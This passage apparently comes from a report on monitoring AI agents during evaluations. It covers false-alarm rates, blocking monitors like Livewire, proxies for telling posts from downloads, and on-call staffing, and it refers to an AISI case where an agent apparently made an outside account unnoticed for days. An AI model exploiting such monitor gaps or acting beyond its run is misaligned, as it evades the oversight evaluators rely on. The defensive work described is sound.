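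A person or program has to read the record during the run to notice a problem in time. False alarms make this difficult. Suppose an automated reviewer wrongly flags one harmless command in 1,000. Over 122 runs of 500 commands each, it would raise about 61 false alarms. At AISI, ten runs deserved attention. The reviewer should therefore rank its alarms, placing an agent's creation of an account on an outside site well above an unusual command.

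To prevent an action, a monitor has to hold it until the check is finished, so a fast alarm is not enough. Jain and colleagues found that every preventive system they surveyed worked this way, and that such checks are generally practical only for infrequent events. Livewire pauses the guest at a suspicious event until the monitor responds, so the guest stays paused if the monitor crashes. Garfinkel and Rosenblum contrast this with network monitors, which usually let traffic continue when they fail.

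An evaluator can reserve these checks for actions that are hard to undo, such as publishing a package, creating an account or posting a message, and record everything else without delaying it. A proxy on an observer machine suits this job because it can distinguish a download from a post once it has decrypted the traffic. A system-call trace or packet log alone usually shows only encrypted data for both, although the host can still pause or end the whole run.

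Someone with the authority to end a run also has to be on duty when an alert comes. The activity at AISI began on a Saturday, and the alert came the following Tuesday.
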